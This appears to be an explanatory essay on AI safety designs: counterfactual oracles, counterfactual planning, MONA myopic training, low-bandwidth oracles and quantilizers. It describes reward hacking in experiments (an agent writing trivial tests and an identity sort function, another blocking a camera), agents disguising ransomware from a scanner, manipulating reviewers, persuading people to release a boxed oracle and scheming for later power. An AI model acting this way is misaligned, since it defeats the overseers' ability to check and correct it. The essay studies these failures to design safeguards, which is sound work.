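A forecaster can reach 10.5 without searching for ways to influence people. Suppose the developers publish a forecast of 6, see a profit of 7.8, and retrain the system on that result. It now forecasts 7.8, and the company earns 8.88. After the next round of retraining, the company earns about 9.53. Each round closes 40% of the remaining gap to 10.5. The forecasts settle because each extra unit of forecast adds only 0.6 units of profit. If each extra unit added more than one, the forecasts would grow without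 limit as long as people kept responding the same way.

A system that searches for the highest score may not choose a stable forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke mention two versions of the squared scoring rule, −(F − o)² and 2Fo − o², which differ only by F². When nobody reads the forecast, the oracle can't affect F², so both versions lead to the same answer. When people do read it, F = 4.2 + 0.6o, and the two versions favour different forecasts. The squared penalty is smallest at the accurate forecast of 10.5, but the other rule becomes 8.4o + 0.2o², which keeps rising as the forecast rises. Under that rule, a forecast of 20 scores 248, although the company then earns only 16.2, while a forecast of 10.5 scores about 110. A designer who chooses between these rules for convenience also decides, perhaps without noticing, whether the oracle should be accurate or should inflate profits as far as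 it can.

A simple forecast of a probability can have the same problem. Suppose that publishing a forecast p makes the chance of a bank failing equal to 0.4 + 0.4p, because some customers withdraw their money when they hear it. A forecast of two thirds is then accurate, because publishing it makes the chance of failure two thirds. If the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting failure as 1 and survival as 0, the expected penalty for this forecast is about 0.22. A forecast of 100% raises the chance of failure to only 80%, but its expected penalty is lower, at 0.20. The forecaster does better by exaggerating, because this makes the outcome easier to predict.

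Forecasts of share prices can work the same way. If forecasts of zero and 50 would each come true once investors believed them, a squared penalty favours whichever price the oracle can predict more exactly. That may be zero, because a bankrupt company's shares may be very predictable, and the penalty doesn't include the harm to the people who worked for the company.

A counterfactual oracle avoids these problems because its score never depends on a published result. However, someone who understands how readers will respond can still adjust the oracle's forecasts after it makes them. For example, an investor who privately knows the response rule can work out that publishing 6 for the company that would earn 6 would raise its profit to 7.8. If the investor then publishes 7.8, the company earns 8.88 instead.

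### Planning in a model that is deliberately wrong

The same approach can work for systems that act. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) proposed giving an agent a model of the world that deliberately differs from reality. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is hypothetical AI that matches or exceeds people at general problem solving. The agent works out which action would have the best expected results in this model, called the planning world, and then takes that action in the real world.

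Holtman introduces the method with a game in which a player throws a green die and a red die and adds the numbers. The altered model of the game has a red die with a six on every side. For the same green roll, the altered score is higher whenever the ordinary red die shows less than six, which happens with probability 5/6. Suppose an agent can buy a bet that pays 1 if the score is at least seven. The bet always pays in the altered game, so an agent that plans with the altered model would buy it for 0.90. In the real game the bet pays only 58% of the time, so the agent loses money on average. Planning with a false model can cause losses like this, so designers have to make the model false only where the benefit outweighs them.

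For a planner with a reviewer, the designers could use a planning world in which the reviewer approves everything. The planner would then have no reason to persuade the reviewer, but it would choose Plan A, worth 10, over Plan B, worth 9. The real reviewer approves A with probability 0.6, so the planner would average 6 by its own objective, about 30% less than the 8.55 it would average by printing B.

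The agent also has to keep its false model when evidence contradicts it. Holtman distinguishes a model used as a theory from a model used as a specification. In the dice game, two ones and a score of 12 prove the model wrong if it is a theory, but mean that the player has broken the rules if it is a specification. Holtman's models specify how an agent should behave, so a difference between the planning world and reality is no reason to correct the planning world. The agent still has to learn about the real world, and Holtman draws a separate diagram for that.

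Holtman uses the approach to design an emergency stop button, and an interlock that stops an agent before it goes through an intelligence explosion, a rapid series of improvements to its own abilities. Another design gives people a terminal through which they can keep improving the agent's reward function, the rule that scores results, and suppresses the agent's incentive to manipulate those people.

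An agent that can change its own reward function could replace it with one that is easier to satisfy. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that avoids this by simulating the futures its actions would lead to and scoring them with its current reward function, so it gains nothing by switching to an easier one. But the agent may still predict that people will use a terminal to install a new function, and that it will then pursue different goals. If that future looks bad by its current function, the agent has a reason to keep people away from the terminal. A planning world in which the terminal never changes anything removes this reason too, because in that world the agent keeps using its current function whatever people type.

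An optimiser with no reason to influence a layer may also have no reason to protect it. Suppose an agent plans as if the reviewer will approve everything, and the fastest way to carry out its plan cuts the power to the reviewer's office. The agent has no reason to avoid the power cut. To give it one, the designers would have to include the value of a working reviewer elsewhere in the objective, without bringing back the incentive to influence the verdict.

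### Where these designs can fail

A counterfactual oracle can answer only questions that a machine can check without help from anyone who has read the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle has a reason to answer correctly only if, after an erasure, someone tests the treatment and the result reaches the automatic system. That system must also be hard to manipulate, since it is the only reader that can still affect the reward. Questions about the distant future are impractical for training. Everitt and colleagues mention advice on keeping the climate healthy for a hundred years, which would take a century to check.

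Training is also slow because the oracle learns only from questions that end in an erasure. If one question in a hundred does, the oracle needs about 50,000 questions to get 500 it can learn from. More frequent erasures would speed up training, but people would lose more of the answers they asked for.

The design needs automatic checking, so it is a poor fit for written plans. If an erasure hides a plan, nobody can carry it out, and there is no result to score. The automatic system could execute the plan itself, but human review is meant to prevent machines from carrying out plans that no person has read. People can instead ask the oracle what would happen if they took an action they had already thought of, as long as they take that action after some of the erasures. They would still have to invent the plans themselves.

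Other oracles can undo the design. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against responding to an erasure by putting the same question to a second oracle. If the first oracle can predict this, its best answer depends on how people will react to the second oracle's forecast. Suppose two oracles forecast earnings for the company that would earn 6, and whenever people lose one forecast, they publish the other. If the second oracle forecasts 6, the first oracle's best answer is 7.8, because that is what the company will earn after the 6 is published. The second oracle's best answer then rises for the same reason. If erasures are rare, both forecasts end up close to 10.5, the self-confirming answer that the design was supposed to avoid.

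A single random draw that erased every oracle's answer at once would prevent this, since no forecast would be left to publish. One laboratory could arrange that for its own systems, but competing companies that each sell forecasts about the same markets would find it much harder.

Both designs also assume that the system has the objective its designers intended. Everitt and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and their diagrams model a system that acts as if it were maximising the reward it received in training, even after training and rewards have ended. The assumption fits a planner whose programmers wrote the scoring rule into the search. Yudkowsky doubted it for systems that learn their behaviour from rewards, arguing that a planner trained on hypothetical problems might end up with aims beyond those problems.

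The company forecasts show how a mismatch could arise. Suppose the developers train an oracle on old records, where its forecasts can't have affected the profits. An oracle that aims to predict profits unaffected by its forecasts will give the same answers as one that aims to match whatever profits actually follow. After release, the first will forecast 6 and the second may forecast 10.5. Randomly erasing forecasts during live use can distinguish the two, because a forecast of 10.5 scores badly whenever it is erased and the profit stays at 6. But this works only on questions where publishing the forecast changes the result, and an oracle that aimed to win trust it could use later could also answer 6 throughout its training.

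## What happens when the optimiser is trained with the layer in place?

An operator who rejects a planner's manipulative paperclip plan will probably also try to stop the planner from printing more like it. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Interpreting Yudkowsky on Deep vs Shallow Knowledge* argued that this correction soon removes the difference between scoring plans by what would happen if they were carried out and scoring them by the effects of showing them to people. Once people start to discourage plans that would work if carried out but that they reject on sight, those plans stop scoring well, and the planner in effect favours plans that work when people read them. Another participant disagreed, but granted that problems could start if developers add a part that learns which plans people like.

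Anyone who trains an AI to write plans has to decide which plans to reward. If they reward plans that sound likely to succeed, whatever the methods, they get plans that nobody is willing to carry out. If they reward only plans that look acceptable, they also reward plans that make something unacceptable look fine. They could instead discard objectionable plans by hand without training the planner on those decisions, which keeps the reader's preferences out of the training but is slow if acceptable plans are rare.

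### How rejections become a training signal

In the earlier example, half of the planner's plans were persuasive, but about 61% of the plans the reviewer approved were. If the planner never receives the reviewer's verdicts, the 61% figure stays the same for as long as the company uses the planner.

Now suppose the developers retrain the planner every month to imitate the plans the reviewer approved. Each round multiplies the odds of a persuasive plan by 0.95/0.6, or about 1.58. The planner's own output is 61% persuasive after one round, 91% after five and 99% after ten. This happens even if the planner has no model of the reviewer, because retraining selects for persuasive plans, as a search over readers' reactions would.

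Verdicts can also influence the optimiser without formal retraining. Engineers may read the log of rejected plans and adjust the objective, or build twenty versions of a planner and release the one with the fewest rejections. A company that wants to keep a layer out of training has to watch for these routes too.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with weak antibiotics, which selects for resistant bacteria. They imagine an agent that learns to make money by controlling a computer and discovers that it can email ransomware. A basic scanner on outgoing code would probably catch this, even if nobody had foreseen it. But if the developers also use the scanner's alarms as a penalty in ordinary training, the agent may learn to disguise the code, and the scanner then catches less than before.

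Keeping a layer's verdicts out of training avoids this problem, but the optimiser then keeps producing the same share of unacceptable outputs. Developers usually want it to improve, so they need a way to train on a reviewer's judgement without teaching the optimiser to get around the reviewer.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, proposed a method for this called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It applies to reinforcement learning on tasks with several steps. At each step the agent takes an action and receives a reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for everything that follows it. Training pushes the action at step i towards the highest expected value of

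r_i + γ r_{i+1} + γ² r_{i+2} + … + γ^(T−i) r_T,

where r_i is the reward at step i, T is the last step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less. MONA replaces this sum with

r_i + A_i,

where A_i is the approval, an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task.

Both ordinary training and MONA can produce agents that plan ahead. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah explain in a post about MONA that the two methods produce this foresight differently. In ordinary training, the agent learns by trial and error which early actions lead to high rewards later, including strategies that no person would have thought of. Under MONA, an early action gets credit for the future only if the overseer expects it to be useful. If an agent stumbles on a trick that leads to a high reward ten steps later, the first step gets no extra reward unless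 the overseer thinks it looks useful.

This can work even if the overseer doesn't detect the trick, as long as the trick's first step looks worse than honest work. First steps often look odd because they contribute nothing to the task. The method therefore targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high total reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps. It does not address single-step reward hacking, such as a chatbot giving a flattering answer because users rate flattery highly.

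Farquhar and colleagues make the claim precise using control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over a variable if it could score higher by setting that variable itself. Let s_i be the state that the action a_i leads to. By their Theorem 3.1, an ordinary agent choosing a_i has a control incentive over s_i, every later state, and every reward from r_i to r_T, while a MONA agent has one only over s_i, r_i and A_i.

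The proof follows the arrows in a causal influence diagram. For any later step j there is a path

a_i → s_i → s_{i+1} → … → s_j → r_j.

The ordinary agent's score includes r_j, so the path connects the action to the score through all the later states. The MONA agent's score for a_i leaves out the later rewards, and no arrow leads from them to anything the score includes.

The approval A_i is still part of the score, so a MONA agent has a reason to persuade the reviewer judging the present step, though not to set up the deception of a later one. Scoring plans as executed would give the agent neither incentive, but developers would have no way to learn from what reviewers think.

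### An agent that writes its own tests

In one of the team's experiments, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved short Python problems by first writing ten tests, each pairing an input with the correct output, and then writing a program. Most of its reward depended on the share of its own tests that the program passed. A fixed copy of the same model rated the tests for correctness but was not told to check whether they covered the whole problem. The set-up stands in for work such as research, where people may have to rely on an AI to help define what counts as success.

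Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement through training. They used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and ran each method with ten different random seeds. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the program also counted towards the choice of tests.

The rating of the tests had a tenth of the weight of the program's score. Suppose easy tests are rated 0.9 and the program passes all of them, while thorough tests are rated 1.0 and the program passes 70%. Ordinary training favours the easy tests, because they total 0.09 + 1.00 = 1.09, against 0.10 + 0.70 = 0.80 for the thorough ones. At the first step, MONA counts only the weighted rating, so it favours the thorough tests by 0.10 to 0.09.

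After about 500 training steps, the agent with ordinary training typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only whether the numbers 1 to 5, already in order, came back in order, and then submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent's program called Python's sorting function. Ordinary training led to higher scores on the agent's own tests, but MONA led to higher scores on a separate set of good tests that weren't used in training.

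It is less clear why the MONA agent wrote good tests. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) asked Lindner, one of the lead researchers, why it didn't write trivial tests, which are still correct and so should get full marks at the first step. Lindner answered that the model had no initial habit of writing trivial tests, and that the rater probably gave slightly higher marks to broader ones despite its instructions. The team never ran a version that rewarded correctness alone. The result therefore seems to depend on an overseer who at least slightly prefers good work. Lindner considers this a fair model of a person who can't fully judge the tests but finds ten identical ones strange.

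The researchers also had to work to make the cheating appear. According to *MONA Three Month Later*, a follow-up by the team, the model in early versions of the test-writing task was so unlikely to cheat that both methods produced honest agents. An experiment with two agents bidding in auctions was inconclusive because ordinary training never settled on the collusion the researchers expected. These experiments can show what MONA does when an agent could learn a multi-step hack, but they provide little evidence about how often that would be the case.

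### Blocking the camera

A simpler experiment allowed longer sequences of actions. An agent moves around a 4×4 grid with two boxes and a hole. It gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for every step. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent is meant to deliver only one. But the agent can block the camera's view with a box and then deliver both. An intended route of 6 steps would earn 0.94, while a hack of 20 steps would earn 1.80.

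The team built most of these agents with value iteration rather than neural networks. Value iteration works backwards through a table of all possible states to find the best action in each, and it let the team set exactly how many steps of future reward the agent takes into account. The agent delivered one box when the horizon was one step, which is MONA, but blocked the camera when the horizon was longer.

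Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval as the reward that an agent that always behaves as intended could still expect from each state. They then added random noise to imitate a poor overseer. With more noise, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably, but even with a lot of noise they could find a horizon at which it performed well and never hacked. The agent's safety here came from the short horizon, and most of its competence came from the approval. With no approval at all, the one-step agent failed at the task, though it hacked less than an agent with very noisy approval.

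The longest safe horizon depends on how hard the hack is. In a version with four semi-transparent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more it needed, the further ahead it could look without learning to hack. Designers of a real system won't know how many steps the easiest hack takes, so they would have to guess low.

The team repeated the comparison with neural networks, averaging ten runs for each method, and got the same contrast. They also started MONA from an agent that already hacked every time. The agent unlearned the hack in about as many steps as a new agent took to learn the intended behaviour. This suggests that MONA does more than steer agents away from discovering the hack, since this agent had already discovered it.

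*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the team's released neural-network data, the agent hacked 91.5% of the time after ordinary training and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. After MONA training, it hacked 0.0% of the time and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath reran the table-based version but not the neural-network training, so these figures confirm the published result without independently replicating it.

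Heath also replaced the ideal approval with a learned one. The approval was one simple classifier's estimate of how likely an action was to belong to intended behaviour, minus another's estimate of how likely it was to belong to a hack. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking may reflect too little training rather than a safe overseer.

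### Why approval has to come before the outcome

Farquhar and colleagues rule out letting the overseer wait to see what an action leads to before judging it, even though waiting could improve the judgement. Their reason is that a successful hack produces outcomes that look good. If those outcomes raised the overseer's approval, the first step of the hack would be rewarded for the outcomes it led to, and MONA would turn back into ordinary training.

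In a loan-approval experiment, MONA stopped a multi-step hack that ordinary training produced, but the hack returned when approval for the first step depended on how a fixed copy of the model completed the second. The agent in training could no longer learn to coordinate its own actions across steps, but it could still learn to steer the fixed copy.

They list six ways to produce the approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

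1. The overseer imagines finishing the task personally and asks whether the action would help.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what the agent does next.
3. The overseer asks a stronger forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen.
4. The overseer finishes the task in a realistic simulator and uses the resulting reward.
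5. The agent finishes the task in the simulator, and the overseer judges the result.
6. The agent finishes the task in the real world, and the overseer passes the final reward back to each action, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

Farquhar and colleagues expect option 2 to be right in many cases, since people can often tell that a step is useful without being able to finish the job themselves. Option 3 has a less obvious risk, because traders in a prediction market make money by correctly predicting the agent's final score. If some of them notice that an action sets up a hack, they will bet on a high score without saying why, and the overseer will approve the action because the forecast is high.

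The rule still lets overseers consider some of what happens. In the replies to the post by Farquhar and colleagues, a reader asked whether a computer-using agent would just learn to produce actions that look good to its judges. One author gave the example of booking a restaurant table. The overseer might carelessly approve a click on the menu link, but would then approve going back and clicking on the booking link, so the agent would be a little inefficient but still useful. He recommended showing the overseer the immediate result of each click, which seemed safe to him and would prevent many silly mistakes.

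### An overseer who foresees too much

An overseer who never sees an action's outcome still has to imagine it to judge the action. In a 2020 critique of myopic training, Ngo pointed out that judging by imagined outcomes can reward the long-term schemes the method is supposed to exclude. In an example of Ngo's that Filan described to Lindner, an AI is writing a book, and a person reads the first paragraph and imagines the rest. The book will be propaganda for AI, but the person foresees only that it will sell well, and approves.

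Filan concluded that an overseer is safe if they either don't foresee the benefit of a hack or understand how that benefit comes about. In the first case they have no reason to approve the hack's first step, and in the second they will refuse. The danger is an overseer who correctly predicts a good result but not the bad way it will be achieved. For example, an AI might propose setting up a company with instructions to maximise profit. The overseer can predict that the company will make money, because that is its purpose, but may not know how it will do so.

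Lindner accepted that an agent could in principle get the highest possible approval this way. He thought training was unlikely to find such a strategy, because each small change towards it would have to look better to the overseer than honest work. He also found it hard to think of realistic cases where someone predicts the future very well without understanding how it comes about, though he agreed that prediction markets are one. Filan's company seems to be another, and a fairly ordinary one, since people often judge firms and software by their results without following how they work. Lindner said the team had no general way to keep expected outcomes from influencing the approval.

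### What the method costs

Single-step hacks were a problem even in the test-writing experiment. The agent sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer, without solving the problem. The researchers discouraged this by penalising long programs. They argue that people can detect and fix such tricks more easily when the whole trick happens within one step, so step size matters. A step might be a single click or a day of research. Lindner advises choosing the longest step in which the agent can't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't recover from. For a very capable agent that step may be short, and nobody has a reliable way to measure the safe length.

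An optimiser trained with MONA also misses good strategies that its overseers don't understand. In a 2016 game against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move, known as move 37, that experts first took for a mistake and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have made such a move difficult or impossible to learn. Filan, who follows computer Go, was less sure, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. He suggested training a Go program with approval from a good amateur and measuring how far it surpasses the amateur. Lindner liked the idea and thought such a program might become much better than people even if it missed some exceptional moves.

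Theory partly supports this. Suppose the approval for each action equals the reward that an expert could expect to earn by taking over afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained MONA agent then does at least as well as the expert from every starting point. If the approval comes from the best possible player instead, the agent matches that player. But both results are about performance on the designers' own reward, and in the camera task the player that does best on that reward is the one that blocks the camera.

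A longer horizon usually makes an agent both more capable and more likely to hack, but not always. The MONA team constructed a small problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. In early 2025 the team advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because those systems could do only limited harm, and recommended better monitoring first.

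*MONA Three Month Later* describes MONA as close to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which chatbot developers were already using. In that method, people typically rate single replies and developers train the chatbot to get higher ratings, with no credit for how the conversation goes later. The difference from MONA grows as developers train agents on long tasks and reward only the final result.

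### Approval-directed agents

The idea behind MONA goes back to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. In his example, an agent called Arthur estimates how highly a person called Hugh would rate each available action if Hugh thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arthur has no goal of its own in the outside world. MONA uses approval as a reward in training, whereas Arthur uses predicted approval to choose each action.

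Critics asked whether Arthur would take control of Hugh to get better ratings. Suppose that Hugh, in his normal state, rates leaving him alone at 6 and tampering with his mind at 0, while an altered Hugh would rate leaving him alone at 0 and tampering at 10. An agent that wanted high ratings would tamper, because it would then get a 10 from the altered Hugh instead of a 6 from the normal one.

Arthur makes a different comparison, because it doesn't count its own action as a cause of Hugh's condition. If p is the probability that the Hugh giving the rating has been altered, Arthur expects a rating of 6(1 − p) for leaving him alone and 10p for tampering, so it tampers only if p is above 0.375. It therefore leaves Hugh alone if it considers tampering unlikely, but tampers if it has come to expect tampering, which confirms the expectation. Designers could solve this by asking only for the ratings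 of a normal Hugh, if they could specify what "normal" means.

Christiano (2016), in *Implicit consequentialism*, explains the advantage of such designs. A machine that does exactly what its user would tell it to do will pursue long-term consequences if the user does, but all of this "flows through the user's head". The designers can't misspecify the machine's goals because they don't specify any. Christiano cautions that the machine may do some optimisation of its own internally, and that users may want it to go beyond what they can work out themselves. MONA has both problems, since its agents learn through optimisation and its overseers may not understand the best plans.

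### Long projects from short tasks

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reached a similar recommendation from a different worry, that a model might perform well in training as part of a strategy to gain power later. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), he put the chance of this at about 25% for a goal-directed model somewhat above human level that understands its situation, if developers train it by standard methods on varied, long-horizon tasks in the real world. A model has a reason to scheme only if its goals reach beyond the training episode, the period over which training pushes it to do well.

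Carlsmith thinks developers make such goals more likely when they train models to pursue long-term aims, whether through long episodes or short ones designed to have that effect. He therefore asks whether anyone needs to train models that way, and how much useful work models with short-term goals could do. He suggests shorter tasks as one fairly simple way to reduce the risk.

People can get long-term results from short-term systems if they do the long-term planning themselves. A research project that takes a year might consist of several hundred tasks, each of which an AI completes without any stake in the next. Lindner proposes something like this for MONA. Developers could let an agent work for an hour and then judge whether its approach is good, instead of letting it work for a day and rewarding the final result. He finds it much easier to recognise a good research proposal than to come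 up with one, so he expects his feedback could train an agent that does better research than he does.

This method requires more judgements. An eight-hour job with hourly feedback needs eight instead of one, and Lindner expects the approval to cost more than the method saves in computing. The method also relies on people noticing when a series of reasonable steps is leading to a bad outcome, and on the people who set the tasks having good aims.

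Short episodes also limit what a model that cares only about reward can gain. Carlsmith notes that even a model with no goals beyond the episode might deceive people or try to escape to score well, especially if the episode is long. But training on short tasks doesn't guarantee short-term goals. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah accept that an agent might reason about its own situation and choose a single action that commits its later selves to a goal it already has. MONA wouldn't reward this, but the kind of agent that does well at the tasks might do it anyway.

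## How much can an optimiser achieve through a narrow output?

Counterfactual oracles and MONA are meant to give an AI system no reason to cause harm, but they may fail if training produces a system with aims its designers didn't intend. A layer that narrows the output works whatever those aims are. A system that can only answer yes or no can't send anyone a dangerous blueprint or a persuasive speech, but it can't send a useful blueprint either, so designers need to know how much a narrow output can still achieve.

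### Counting choices in bits

A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. An output of n bits can specify one of 2^n options, so ten bits can specify one of 1,024 and twenty bits can specify one of about a million. Bits also measure how selective a search is. Returning the best of ten plans takes about 3.3 bits of selection, and returning the best of a million takes about 20.

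Suppose doctors give an AI a list of 1,024 approved drugs and ask which one is most likely to help with a rare disease. The answer takes ten bits. Finding it may take an enormous amount of work, but the doctors know every option on the list and can test the chosen drug in a trial. A DNA string of 1,000 letters takes 2,000 bits, because each letter is one of four. An AI that can only choose from the drug list cannot send one.

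The count is meaningful only if it includes everything the optimiser contributes. If the AI also wrote the list of 1,024 candidates, the ten bits cover only its final choice and leave out the selection that went into the list. Timing can carry information too. An AI that can choose which second of an hour to answer in has 3,600 options, which adds nearly 12 bits, more than the ten in the answer itself.

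### A limit from control theory

In 2000, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on how much information can help anyone to control a system. They measure uncertainty about the system by its entropy, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out what state it is in. A closed-loop controller observes the system before acting, and an open-loop controller acts without observing it. The limit is

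ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I,

where ΔH_closed is the entropy a controller removes when it observes the system, ΔH_open is the most it could remove without observing it, and I is the number of bits it learns by observing. Each bit of information therefore removes at most one extra bit of uncertainty.

For example, a lamp might be equally likely to be on or off, and a controller can either leave the switch alone or flip it. The controller cannot make the lamp's state more predictable without looking. Looking once provides one bit of information, which is enough to make sure the lamp is always off. Some controls need no information. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, give the example of a hand brake, which works the same way whatever the car is doing.

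For an oracle, the controller is the group of people who act on its answer. An n-bit answer gives them at most n bits of information about the world, so the maximum uncertainty they can remove rises by at most n bits.

The theorem counts a system's possible states regardless of how good or bad they are, so it doesn't limit how much one bit can matter. A bit that settles whether a lamp is on counts the same as one that settles whether an army launches a missile. A one-bit answer can also start something that gathers its own information. If "yes" leads people to switch on a robot with cameras, the robot may collect millions of bits, which the limit then has to include.

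Touchette and Lloyd also apply the limit to chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties keep growing. If the uncertainty doubles at every step whatever the controller does, the controller has to learn at least one bit per step to keep the uncertainty from growing. A single short answer can't steer such a system for long, though a regular series of them might.

### An oracle with a list of allowed answers

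Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a list of allowed answers. They again assume that some message would persuade people to release the oracle. They mention informal role-playing games in which the person playing the oracle talked another player into letting it out surprisingly often. The oracle can't send such a message if it isn't on the list. For more general questions, the designers could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones.

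The reward depends on what happens after people read the answer. If the list contains companies and the question is whose shares will do best next week, the reward could be

R = (m − r) / (m − 1),

where m is the number of companies and r is the chosen company's rank at the end of the week. The best company earns a reward of 1 and the worst earns 0.

The oracle's reward must cover only one episode, meaning one question and its answer. If later rewards also counted, the oracle might give a series of answers that are individually safe but together lead to its release.

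Answering also must not change which answer is correct. Suppose an oracle is asked which of two companies' shares will rise more, and without an answer A's would rise by 5% and B's by 3%. If being named adds one percentage point, only A is correct, because A rises more whether the oracle names A (6% against 3%) or B (5% against 4%). But if being named adds four points, either answer would be correct, because naming A leads to 9% against 3% and naming B leads to 7% against 5%. The oracle gets the full reward either way, so the reward doesn't favour A. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider such questions the worst to ask, because the oracle determines the outcome instead of describing it. A counterfactual oracle avoids this because its reward comes only from answers nobody reads.

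The low-bandwidth design can handle some questions that a counterfactual oracle can't, because people can judge the results themselves. To find out which research project on a list is most promising, they could fund the oracle's choice and another picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. Their judgement can be entirely subjective, but the oracle is then rewarded for choosing the project that will impress them most. The episode also lasts as long as the projects do.

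### Two safe answers can be unsafe together

Suppose the designers are confident that any message of up to five bits is safe, but they have a question with 1,024 possible answers. The full answer takes ten bits, so they ask one oracle for the first five and another for the last five. Each oracle can send any of 32 messages, all of which the designers trust. But the two messages can combine in 32 × 32 = 1,024 ways, and the designers haven't assessed whether the combinations are safe. Similarly, bleach and an ammonia-based cleaner can each be safe to use alone, but mixing them produces a toxic gas.

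If people can check the first half of the answer on its own, they can reward the first oracle and shut it down before starting the second. But if checking it requires the second half, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, and both get more reward if that message gets them released. Ten five-bit answers have about 10^15 possible combinations.

The drug list avoids this problem, even if two oracles each give half of the answer, because regulators have approved all 1,024 drugs. The danger comes from trusting messages just because they are short, without knowing what they could mean when combined.

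### Picking at random from the best options

Nobody can write a list of every acceptable plan for a complicated task. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed replacing the list with a source of options that people already trust. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes her design, called a quantilizer, which works in three steps:

1. Start with a trusted distribution D over possible actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them.
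2. Rank the actions by their expected score on the objective.
3. Choose at random from the top fraction q, keeping the relative weights from D.

If q is 1, the system imitates the person. As q gets closer to zero, the system becomes more like an ordinary optimiser limited to things the person might do.

A quantilizer can make any action at most 1/q times as likely as it was in D. If Q(a) is its probability of choosing action a, and h(a) is the harm from that action, then

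Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q,

so the expected harm, which is the sum of Q(a) × h(a) over all actions, is at most 1/q times the expected harm from D. Suppose a person would cause a disaster one time in a million, and q is 1%. The quantilizer causes a disaster at most one time in 10,000, and it reaches that rate only if every disastrous action is among the top 1%. If a disastrous action has the highest score of all, an ordinary optimiser chooses it every time.

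This protection doesn't require anyone to know which actions are harmful. In one of MIRI's examples, an AI is supposed to reduce deaths from cancer, but its flawed objective favours making people die of something else first. A quantilizer is unlikely to do this if the people it imitates would almost never do it. For the same reason, it is unlikely to build an ordinary optimiser and hand it the task.

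Taylor also proved that, in a certain sense, no other method gives a better guarantee. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) explains that this applies when the designers know that D causes little hidden harm on average, but don't know which actions cause it. Any method that makes one action much more likely than it was under D could be favouring the harmful one. The LessWrong post *When to use quantilization* applies this to agents that maximise their score minus a penalty for unusual actions, and argues that they tend to settle on a single action. If that action had a one-in-a-billion chance under D, always choosing it could multiply the harm by a billion.

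### Taking the best of n samples

Developers of language models often use a simpler method called best-of-n. The model writes n answers, a second program called a reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* recommends this as an easier way to get nearly the same benefit as a quantilizer.

The harm rises at most n-fold. An answer can win only if it is among the n samples, and the chance that a harmful answer is among them is at most n times its chance of appearing in one sample. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use a formula that shows where the increase happens. If u is an answer's position in the ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, best-of-n multiplies its probability by

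n × u^(n−1).

This factor is n for the best possible answer and falls quickly for lower-ranked ones. With n = 100, an answer at the 99th percentile becomes about 37 times as likely, and the median answer is almost never chosen.

Best-of-100 and a quantilizer with q = 1% both make harm at most 100 times as likely. But best-of-100 returns an answer outside the top 1% about 37% of the time, which the quantilizer never does. Both are also forms of narrow output. Picking the best of 1,024 samples from a trusted source is like giving a ten-bit answer to a question whose options came from that source.

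### When the bounds are too loose

The bounds help only when the trusted source is already very safe. If a person causes serious harm 2% of the time and q is 1%, the bound on the expected rate of serious harm is 200%, which is uninformative because no rate can exceed 100%.

Quantilizers also become weak when the task needs something the source almost never produces. If a person would write a workable plan to cure a disease once in a trillion attempts, a quantilizer needs a q of around one in a trillion to have a good chance of finding it. At that q, the bound no longer usefully limits the chance of a disaster that the person would cause one time in a million. Quantilizers suit tasks that people sometimes do well and the AI needs to do well more consistently.

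Repeated choices can multiply the risk. Suppose a disaster requires a particular sequence of ten actions, which a person would take one time in a trillion. A quantilizer that chooses each action separately with q = 10% could make each step ten times as likely and the whole sequence ten billion times as likely, raising the chance of disaster to one in 100. If it chose a complete ten-step plan with q = 10%, the chance would be at most one in 100 billion, but it would select much less strongly for good plans. Commenters on *Explained simply quantilizers* mention the same problem for a share-trading system that makes a separate choice each day, and MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

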